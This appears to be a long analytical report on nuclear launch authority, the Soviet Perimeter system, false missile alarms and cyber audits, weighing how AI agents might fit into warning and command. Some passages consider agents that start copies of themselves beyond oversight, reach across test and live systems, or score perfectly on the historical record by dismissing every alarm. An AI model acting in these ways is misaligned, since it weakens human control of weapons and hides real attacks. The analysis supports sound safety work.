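President Eisenhower went further than a sealed letter by predelegating authority to use nuclear weapons to senior commanders. Historians had known of this since the early 1980s, but few of the papers were public until the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved detailed instructions for the commanders of US forces in the Atlantic and Europe and of Strategic Air Command.

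These instructions served positive control by keeping retaliation possible after a surprise attack on Washington. Eisenhower tried to limit the danger to negative control through careful wording. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces more than a year of revisions. Eisenhower wanted to prevent anyone from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require it. Commanders could use the authority only until they could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower expected only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else.

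Even so, the permission was broad. Except where they mentioned missiles, the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces overseas. If Soviet bloc tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone. Burr notes that this fitted Eisenhower's idea of deterrence and NATO's plans at the time, which called for early nuclear use in a large European war.

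Officials who inherited the policy had doubts about it. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Soviet operation might "start the thermonuclear holocaust" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. Three months after the crisis, McNamara said he feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide to launch. But in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version, which the documents describe as "basically the same". McNamara's reversal suggests that it was hard to give up a protection against decapitation when no better one was available.

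### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared a strike that would kill them before they could give an order. Blair (2014) writes that they rejected the American solution of delegating launch authority because it was unacceptable in a political culture of central control. Instead, they built deep bunkers and a backup system called Perimeter, which entered service in January 1985.

Perimeter is mainly a means of communication. Its command rockets carry radio equipment instead of warheads. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Pavel Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces, explains that a command rocket would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. Western writers often call the system "Dead Hand". In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Podvig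 considers this not quite correct and applies the name to the wider Soviet approach to command, in which Perimeter was one channel among many.

In Podvig's account of that approach, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" after the warning network detected an attack. This made it possible to send a launch order but did not itself launch anything. Command posts then waited for the order. A central or reserve post could give it independently only if three conditions held: its equipment confirmed that it had lost contact with the supreme commander, sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, and the supreme commander had already given permission. Retaliation without further orders therefore required the leader to allow it in advance and officers in a protected post to later decide to send the order.

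Perimeter was closer to advance delegation than Blair's contrast implies, because the officers in the bunker gained authority to launch once contact was lost. The main difference is that Eisenhower's instructions stood for years, while a Soviet leader would have given permission during a particular crisis or attack. Perimeter also removed the silo crews from the last step, so fewer people could have stopped a mistake made in the bunker.

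The Soviet system also had a check on its leader that the United States does not have. It would not accept a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the warning network. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defense minister would have had to order staff at the central command post to generate that signal by hand. Podvig's chapter notes that this let the military prevent the supreme commander from deciding alone on a first strike.

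#### How automatic was it?

In 1993 Blair called the system a "doomsday machine". He described a small team performing certain mechanical steps while the rest was "totally automated". His evidence came from interviews with its designers and operators, US officials who confirmed key details, and a test on November 13, 1984. In that test, a command rocket relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched itself toward Kamchatka. The test showed that missiles could obey a broadcast order without a crew, but not that a machine could decide to send one. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Perimeter and was Blair's source, later clarified that the final decision had stayed with people in a protected command post, according to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*

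Soviet engineers designed a version that would have removed those people. A Pentagon contractor's interviews in Moscow conflict on whether it was ever installed. In Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, says that a system was in place that would fire the command rockets when it sensed light, radioactivity and pressure, but that it stayed off except in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, told the interviewers that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it was never built. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had stopped work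 on automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable, while several other officials said the Soviets had deployed one.

A 1985 document supports Surikov and Danilevich. In it, Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official for the defense industry, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. He would have had little reason to write this if such a system were already running. Podvig's chapter describes an early plan to launch the command rockets automatically unless someone sent an order to stop within a set time. Planners abandoned this plan because they might not be able to stop the process. An automatic trigger probably never entered Soviet service, although the evidence is too thin to rule it out.

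A more recent dispute concerns Perimeter's present status. In September 2026 Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system*, part of a joint investigation with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, reported on a large construction project inside a mountain in the Urals. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), the investigators reviewed about 2.5 million documents and found orders for about 20,000 metric tons of steel. They also cited articles by retired Major General Viktor Khalin, who helped develop Perimeter and wrote that the site could carry out an "automatic retaliatory strike".

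Podvig agrees that Russia has greatly upgraded the site but objects to the word "reactivated", because Russia never switched the system off. Viktor Yesin, a retired general, had already said in an interview quoted by the blog Russian Defense Policy that Perimeter was working and had been improved. Khalin's claim is harder to assess. He distinguishes an "automated" mode, in which a person makes the last decision, from an "automatic" one, which needs no further decision once leaders switch the system on. Podvig writes that this capability already existed in the 1980s. That is hard to reconcile with his 2006 statement that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", unless he means that designers provided for a mode that commanders never used. Steel and cable purchases cannot settle the question, and no public evidence shows that Russia operates the system in automatic mode.

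Podvig also argues that the distinction matters less than it appears to. If an officer deep in a mountain turns a key whenever a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the key would do much the same thing. He worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when people assess the warning data and leaders decide on the preliminary command.

The United States has built no equivalent trigger. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* quotes Robert Hopkins, a historian and former Air Force pilot, who explains that silence from a missile crew leads to more inquiries, not a launch. In Blair's view, the closest American counterpart was advance delegation of authority, which gave people the role that Soviet designers had considered giving to sensors.

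### Gaps in the record

Much of this history depends on what governments chose to release. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a published copy of the instructions to Strategic Air Command, gives the purpose of the delegation but not all of its restraints. It omits the entire section on operational limits, as well as what the commander could do after a nuclear attack if he lost contact with the Joint Chiefs. Burr reports that the Defense Department's representative apparently resisted full release because some passages related to war plans still in effect.

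Later releases can also change what is known about delegation. In 1998 the National Security Archive had no declassified papers on delegation after March 1964, but in 2012 it announced evidence of plans for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was accidental or conventional. The public does not know whether any advance delegation remains in force.

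The Soviet record is thinner, and its sources overlap. Podvig warns in his chapter that there is almost no information about Russian command, and he relies heavily on Blair and Yarynich. Yarynich was also Blair's source, so agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it looks. Even the basic strategy is uncertain. Korobushin said the main aim was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, but Podvig now describes the main approach since the early 1970s as waiting out the attack and then retaliating.

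### What the arrangements assume

Each of these arrangements depends on knowing who can act. Eisenhower could name the commanders who held his instructions and send an official to make sure they all understood them the same way. An AI agent that can call other programs or start copies of itself would make such a list hard to keep. The 1977 change at Minuteman also shows that a safeguard against one kind of actor can depend on controlling another. One crew member could sleep because nobody in the room had the code, but the lock would no longer provide that protection if an agent had access to the stored codes or to the messages that carry them.

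*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) notes that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. For example, a command rocket repeats the order it received, and a lock compares one code with another. Soviet planners could predict what even the automatic version of Perimeter would do, but they rejected that version because they might be unable to stop it. An AI agent would raise the same worry, and planners would be less able to predict what it would do.

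Crews also had to be able to doubt an order. Podvig recounts an episode from Yarynich's book in which the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces mistakenly sent a preliminary command. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognized the command as an error. Their judgment protected negative control but could have weakened positive control, because if the command had been genuine, most of the force would have been slow to prepare. Engineers could train an agent to question a suspicious command, but copies of one agent would vary much less in their reactions than these divisions did.

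## Incident reports: false warnings and an accidental launch

Several times between 1979 and 1995, displays in the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia showed a missile attack that was not happening, and staff had minutes to work out why. Like the Soviet missile divisions that disregarded a mistaken command, they had to doubt their own equipment. Two later accidents, a public alert in Hawaii and an Indian missile that landed in Pakistan, happened outside nuclear warning systems, but safeguards also failed to stop a mistake in both. No AI agent took part in any of these events, so any account of what one would have done is an inference from how the people and machines behaved.

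### The rule that two kinds of sensor must agree

The fullest public account of US warning procedures in this period is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). It explains that staff cross-checked infrared satellites against ground radars, because few things other than a missile can set off both. For example, a rocket body falling out of orbit can look like an attack on radar, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

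On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon generated a false launch report. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke William Odom, a White House military aide. Odom later told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that the call had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

Four command posts evaluated reports by conference call: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center, and its alternate in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine calls from January 1979 through June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. There were so many because designers had made the satellites sensitive enough not to miss a launch. Officers escalated four times to a threat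 assessment conference, which brought in more senior people and began steps to protect the forces. Nobody had ever convened the highest level, a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

The two-sensor rule governed the judgment that an attack was under way, but before that judgment Strategic Air Command could send bomber crews to their aircraft on a single unconfirmed indication. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained why in Brown (1980), *False Missile Alerts*. In the 1950s and 1960s some armed bombers were always in the air, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, where a missile from a nearby submarine could destroy them while staff waited for confirmation. The command therefore had to raise their readiness on any warning, however unlikely it might look afterward.

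### Test data on a live display, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass Soviet attack. The computers automatically sent the same warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The attack was a test scenario that had entered the live system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one looked like a full-scale strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

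*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Brown's explanation to President Carter. Within 60 seconds, officials at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working. Brown wrote that the conference conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes and reports that the test data was on the live system for three.

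Brown emphasized that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that the nuclear forces had not gone on higher alert. But NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that no one had told the top US leaders at the time.

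Officials told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But after four months of tests, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. Hartinger (1980) left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was denied for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a separate test center for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress.

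An agent that could read the satellite and radar feeds might have noticed that they contradicted the warning display, but people noticed this within a minute. An agent that saw only the display would have done worse, because engineers had written the scenario to look like an attack. The useful remedy was to keep test data away from the live system. An agent with accounts on both the test and live computers would have weakened that separation by creating another path between them.

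### A faulty chip, June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 started with a fault in the equipment that carried NORAD's reports to the other command posts. Podvig reconstructed the events of June 3 on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), from the Senate report and declassified memoranda. These sources disagree on some details but support the following sequence.

| Washington time | What the displays showed | What people did |
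|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | |
| 2:27 | | Strategic Air Command sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | Strategic Air Command: clear | NORAD reported no detections; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
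| 2:39 | | The Pentagon duty officer convened a missile display conference |
| 2:49–2:51 | | The officer raised it to a threat assessment conference; the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54–2:58 | | NORAD formally reported no attack; the conference and the bomber alert ended |

The president's airborne command post also taxied into position for takeoff. By then the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's display and the watch officer told the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

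The best-known story about these alarms may also come from this night. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, retold Brzezinski's account of three phone calls from Odom at about three in the morning. Odom reported 250 missiles in the first call and 2,200 in the second. In the third, a minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom said that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls on November 9, 1979, and Gates's mention of an exercise tape fits that date. However, the hour and the jump in numbers fit June 3 better, and the Archive has since published Odom's comment on that night's conference: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

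#### Why the numbers appeared, and why staff doubted them

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its circuits worked. The message had the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that NORAD's own screen never showed the false numbers because it received its data by another route. NORAD's staff also could not see what their equipment was sending to the other posts.

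Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for judging the data false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The second and third reasons depended on seeing the raw, inconsistent data.

Yet the alarm lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the duty officer raised the conference to a higher level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, since NORAD had already assessed the information as false at 2:40. He suspects that the operators' checklists had no option for distrusting the display. Raising the conference level also triggered protective measures, which is why the Pacific aircraft took off long after staff had stopped believing in the attack.

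On June 6, NORAD was running its computers in the June 3 configuration to find the fault when the false numbers returned. A program installed to catch them failed. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start engines. It ended their alert 17 minutes after the first false display, although NORAD had rejected the warning within about four minutes. Podvig thinks the second alert was hard to justify, because everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors.

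#### What changed

NORAD gave its line-check messages a format that could not be mistaken for an attack report. It also installed a display of its outgoing messages and added programs to confirm that each one matched the original data. The command posts kept a voice line open so that they could quickly compare what they saw. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with data received directly from the sensors before alerting crews. The Joint Chiefs directed that no one move forces because of a computer-generated warning unless sensor data confirmed it.

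The chip was probably the cause, but this was never quite certain. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Podvig adds that random twos don't explain the 6 missiles displayed on June 6 or the 9,000 displayed during a six-second episode on May 28.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO's auditors wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgments concern different risks. An attack would have required many more authorized steps, but a faulty chip had led bomber crews to start their engines twice in four days, and Soviet observers might have noticed.

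#### Would an agent have helped?

A program that compared NORAD's report with the direct sensor data could have shown within seconds that they disagreed. Such a program would not have needed AI, and the Air Force achieved much the same result with a new instruction to its duty officers and ordinary error checks. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false positives by combining data from several sensors. But the sensors produced no false positive in June 1980, and combined data sent through the same faulty equipment could have been just as corrupted.

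An agent might even have made the error harder to recognize. If it had turned the numbers into a clear written assessment, staff might not have seen the odd patterns that made them suspicious. Podvig argues that if the false display had been a sophisticated algorithm's assessment of the situation, a call to NORAD might not have resolved the question if nobody there understood how the algorithm had produced it.

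### How much a second sensor adds

The following calculation, which uses invented figures, shows why staff gave so much weight to the fact that the sensors had detected nothing. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way during any given check. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks when there is no attack.

In 10 million checks there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would report 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms would be real, so after one alarm the chance of an attack is about 1%. That chance is about a thousand times higher than before the alarm, but a false alarm is still by far the most likely explanation.

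A second sensor with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore 98 in 108, or about 91%.

An agent that rereads the first sensor's data and repeats its conclusion would agree with all 10,099 alarms, true and false. The chance of an attack would stay at 1%, however confident or detailed the agent's report. To improve on that, the agent would have to use information that the sensor's software had ignored. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes one possibility, in which AI compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. How much this would help depends on how much of the signature the existing software uses.

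The probability of an attack before any alarm matters as much as the sensors. The last column of this table assumes a severe crisis in which that probability is 1 in 100.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, starting from 1 in 100,000 | Chance of attack, starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, repeated by an agent that rereads the same data | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, confirmed by a source that repeats a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms | 9% | 99% |
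| Alarms from two independent sensors | 91% | 99.99% |
| One alarm, while an independent sensor that should see the attack reports nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

In 1979 and 1980, staff faced a situation close to the one in the last row of the table's ordinary-day column. Independent sensors were working and had detected nothing, so an attack was extremely unlikely. Sagan argued that the same alarms could have led to more dangerous actions if relations with Moscow had been worse or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. The table supports his point about worse relations, since a single alarm that would be almost negligible on an ordinary day becomes strong evidence of an attack during a crisis.

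The third row applies to an AI system that learns from the system it is supposed to check, or reads some of the same data. If the two systems share even a small fraction of their errors, the second opinion loses most of its benefit on an ordinary day. The last row depends on timing, because a radar that detects nothing is reassuring only once the missiles should have come into its view. In September 1983, a Soviet officer had to make his judgment before that point.

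### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

Early on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) places the event in a period of high tension over new missiles in Europe. The satellite system reported the launch of one US land-based missile, and then four more. Petrov later said that he had decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false and had reported this to his superiors.

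Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected a US attack to involve a barrage of missiles rather than five, and he doubted the satellites, as Physics Today recounts. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, although it could not have picked up the missiles until several minutes after launch. He also knew the warning system well. He spent most of his time adjusting its software, and it had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

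A rare alignment of the satellites with sunlight reflected from high clouds caused the false warning. Soviet operators could later check such signals against a satellite in a different orbit. No public document shows that Soviet nuclear forces changed their readiness that night.

#### Did Petrov prevent a war?

Many accounts credit Petrov with saving the world. In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig agrees that Petrov did the right thing under pressure but rejects the claim that he saved the world. That claim assumes Soviet leaders were ready to launch on warning, which Podvig thinks Western writers took for granted because the United States worked that way. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations also denied that one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. Its statement, quoted by RFE/RL, said leaders would have needed confirmation from several systems.

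The mission had an obvious interest in making Soviet controls look sound. Podvig's argument is more credible, but it depends on a reading of Soviet strategy that Varfolomei Korobushin, the former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, contradicted. Petrov's report probably mattered but was not the last barrier. A Soviet launch order first required a "missile attack" signal, so a mistaken confirmation would have removed one protection and started a very short debate among leaders, with an unknown outcome.

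An agent reading only the satellite data would have faced the situation in the second row of the table, and might have confirmed the alarm. To match Petrov's judgment, it would have needed to question the system supplying its data and know what an attack would probably look like. Agahi similarly argues that current AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to interpret them.

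Petrov's reasoning also had a weakness, because a small strike could have been an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Fear of such an attack was one reason for building Perimeter. "Nobody starts a war with five missiles" was a good guess that night, but an agent programmed to follow it as a firm rule could ignore the kind of attack Soviet leaders most feared.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

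On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They detected a rocket that was bigger and flew higher than those usually launched from the site, and it resembled a US submarine-launched missile. A single missile on such a path might have been meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

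The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who used his portable command terminal, often called the nuclear briefcase. He announced the next day that it was the first time he had done so. Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that officers needed about eight minutes to determine that the rocket was heading out to sea and posed no threat. By then, the deadline for deciding on a response was only a few minutes away.

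Analysts still disagree about how serious the alarm was. Blair treated it as evidence that Russia's reliance on early warning had become dangerous. Skeptics reply that activating the briefcase is a step in consulting the president, not in launching a weapon, and that no public evidence shows missile crews went on higher alert. Some commentators at the time suspected Yeltsin of exaggerating to look strong during an unpopular war in Chechnya. Russia has published no inquiry that could settle the matter. There is fairly good evidence that the alarm reached Yeltsin, but not that he came close to ordering a launch.

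An agent might have helped more in this incident than in any of the others. The diplomatic notice that would have explained the radar track was already in Moscow, but in the wrong office. An agent that could read both diplomatic notices and warning data might have connected the two in seconds. It would have needed a reliable way to tell that the notice was genuine and described this rocket, since an error could lead staff to dismiss a real attack.

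A reliable procedure for passing on launch notices would have served the same purpose without giving any program access to the warning system. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a joint center in Moscow to exchange launch data, but they never opened it.

### Two accidents outside nuclear warning

#### Hawaii, January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that included the words "This is not a drill." There was no missile, and no sensor had given a false reading. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the US alert system, found that the alert resulted from an unannounced exercise at a change of shift.

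A supervisor had played staff a recording that contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert told investigators he had believed the attack was real, but others in the room understood it was an exercise. He had to confirm his choice in the software, but no one else had to agree to it.

The military told the agency within minutes that there was no threat, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. It had prepared a message for an attack but not for a false alarm. Afterward it required two people to approve an alert and wrote a standard correction.

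This civil alert could not launch anything, but it is relevant because a mistaken message was much easier to send than to withdraw. An agent that checked for a military report of a missile before releasing the alert could have stopped it, but the second person the agency later required could have stopped it too. An agent in the officer's place would have received the same contradictory instructions, and nothing in the record suggests it would have interpreted them better. It might also have acted before a colleague could object.

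#### The BrahMos launch, March 2022

On March 9, 2022, an Indian Air Force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which crossed the border and came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's military said that it had tracked the missile from launch and that the missile had flown 124 kilometers into Pakistan in less than four minutes. The missile carried no live warhead and killed no one.

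India acknowledged the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022 the air force said its court of inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. In later court proceedings over one of the dismissals, the government said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached. India did not publish the full inquiry, and the joint inquiry Pakistan requested never took place.

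Pakistan did not fire back. *Bloomberg* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Pakistan's military had prepared a similar missile to strike India but held back because the first assessment suggested that something was wrong. If so, doubts like Petrov's about a single missile may have mattered here too, although this missile was real and people had to judge the intent behind it.

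An agent that monitored the launcher might have warned the crew about the connectors, if the equipment reported their state. A physical interlock that blocked firing during maintenance would have been simpler and would not have depended on the crew heeding a warning. On the Pakistani side, an agent that sped up planning for retaliation could have made the outcome worse by shortening the time officers spent in doubt. The public record does not show how long those officers deliberated or what would have changed their minds.

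### A small and selective record

Counts of false warnings differ by source. In March 1978, Brzezinski told Carter that there had been seven since 1960 (*Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, 1978). Hart and Goldwater's count of 147 possible threats in 18 months is not comparable, because it included real launches and other detections. Neither figure includes every computer fault. NORAD kept no record of those faults before June 1980, although its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year.

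Secrecy limits the record further. The alarm of May 28, 1980, did not become public until 2012. In January 2025 the US government declassified the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memorandum written days after the June alarms, but withheld a passage on the procedures commands were to follow. The Soviet and Russian cases depend much more on later recollections. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) dates the popularity of Petrov's story in Western media to 1993, ten years after the alarm. The detailed evidence therefore comes mainly from one country over eight months, so calculating a rate of dangerous false alarms from it would be unwise.

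These cases are also subject to survivorship bias. Historians can study them because none ended in nuclear war, and the ones with a skeptical officer make memorable stories. They provide little evidence of how often staff believed a false alarm for longer or took a more dangerous step that nobody reported.

Every nuclear attack warning in this record was false, so the record cannot show whether people would recognize a real one. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right each time, and an AI agent trained or tested on this history could earn a perfect score by doing the same, then fail to report an actual attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who had dealt so well with erroneous data could also have handled a real attack if one had followed. In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

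## Security audits: what is known about cyber weaknesses in nuclear command

At about two in the morning on October 23, 2010, launch centers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. The cause was a fault, but the crews did not know at the time whether it was an intruder. President Obama ordered a review of whether an outsider could break into the nuclear arsenal and launch an attack, and the government classified the result. Other assessments, published at least in part, support a fairly firm conclusion about US weapon systems in general but a much weaker one about nuclear command.

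### The missile outage of 2010

The Air Force described the outage as minor. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, quotes a spokesman who saw no sign of a malicious cause and said security forces had checked all 50 sites by camera. The missiles made up one-ninth of the US land-based force, according to Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it had never lost the ability to launch them, because an airborne launch center could have taken over.

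That assurance concerns only positive control. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, based partly on internal Air Force emails and transcripts of phone calls, reports that nobody could have halted an unauthorized launch attempt while contact was lost. No one made such an attempt, but for 45 minutes the crews on the ground lacked a means of preventing a launch that the force could still carry out.

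A circuit card that a maintenance worker had installed about ten hours earlier caused the outage. Borja (2020) explains in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM* that this one card in one launch center cut off all five centers that controlled the squadron. The five centers serve as backups for one another, so the outage was a common-mode failure.

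Similar cards had also caused the Air Force to briefly lose the ability to monitor a whole squadron in June 1998 and again that August. Investigators recommended changes at the time, but the official report on the 2010 outage found that the Air Force had never made some of them, and that those changes might have prevented or shortened the outage. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on new hardware and software to prevent another outage.

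The review that Obama ordered, code-named Red Domino, produced an 88-page report in December 2011. People familiar with it disagree about what it found. Bruce Blair wrote in a 2017 article, reprinted by Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, that officials involved in the investigation had described several deficiencies. By Blair's account, one deficiency left Minuteman missiles open to a cyberattack that would disable them. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who helped write the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean".

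Morris had direct knowledge of the report, while Blair relied on what others said. They may have defined "serious weakness" differently, or Blair's sources may have been describing a wider search that continued after the first findings. If Blair was right, the weakness mainly threatened positive control, since a disabled missile cannot carry out a valid order.

### The Defense Science Board's studies

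The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) examined the whole Department of Defense. The board gives independent advice to the secretary of defense. Its 24-member task force spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings.

The task force sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the lowest two mostly use known flaws, and those in the middle two can discover new ones. Those in the top two can spend billions of dollars and many years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. The task force put only a few countries in the top two tiers, including the United States, China and Russia.

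The Defense Science Board's 2013 report "Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat" concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical information systems would work under attack from a top-tier opponent. Its evidence included military exercises in which small teams of the Defense Department's own testers had disrupted the forces they were testing, using tools that anyone could download. The disruption was typically so great that the organizers had to restart the exercise without the cyberattack.

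The task force made a narrower finding about nuclear forces, that nobody had assessed most of the systems from end to end against a top-tier cyberattack. The department did regularly check them for reliability and readiness, and a 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the question for land-based missiles. The task force did not claim to have found a way to break into the systems. It recommended that Strategic Command take responsibility for keeping nuclear command and the delivery systems available during such an attack.

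General C. Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, responded at a Senate hearing in March 2013 that he was "very concerned" about a possible cyberattack but confident that no significant vulnerability would cut the president off from the forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Study Sees Cyber Risk for U.S. Arsenal*. He said that many of the links were direct wired connections between two points, separate from any larger network. But he agreed that a comprehensive assessment was needed, according to Nextgov's *Officials Worry About Vulnerability of Global Nuclear Stockpile to Cyber Attack* (2013). Secret reviews may have justified his confidence, but they could not have amounted to the comprehensive assessment he said was still to come.

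A senator then asked whether Russia and China could stop a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles. "Senator, I don't know," Kehler answered. Almost all public information on this subject concerns the United States, although someone who captured any country's nuclear forces could start a war.

The US military tests positive control from end to end, but without enemy interference. The Nautilus Institute describes a requirement for tests that run from sending a message to releasing a weapon, and lists simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. Strategic Command does not combine its measure of how well crews carry out orders with its measure of how reliably the weapons work, so the overall probability that an order would succeed is unknown even in ordinary conditions. A cyberattack would add further uncertainty.

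In 2017 a second Defense Science Board task force called for an annual assessment of the nuclear deterrent against the most capable attackers, and for a program to certify nuclear forces and their command systems against remote attack, disloyal insiders and compromised suppliers. According to Federal News Network, the task force also advised that new nuclear weapon systems should not be "networked by default".

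### Tests of weapons under development

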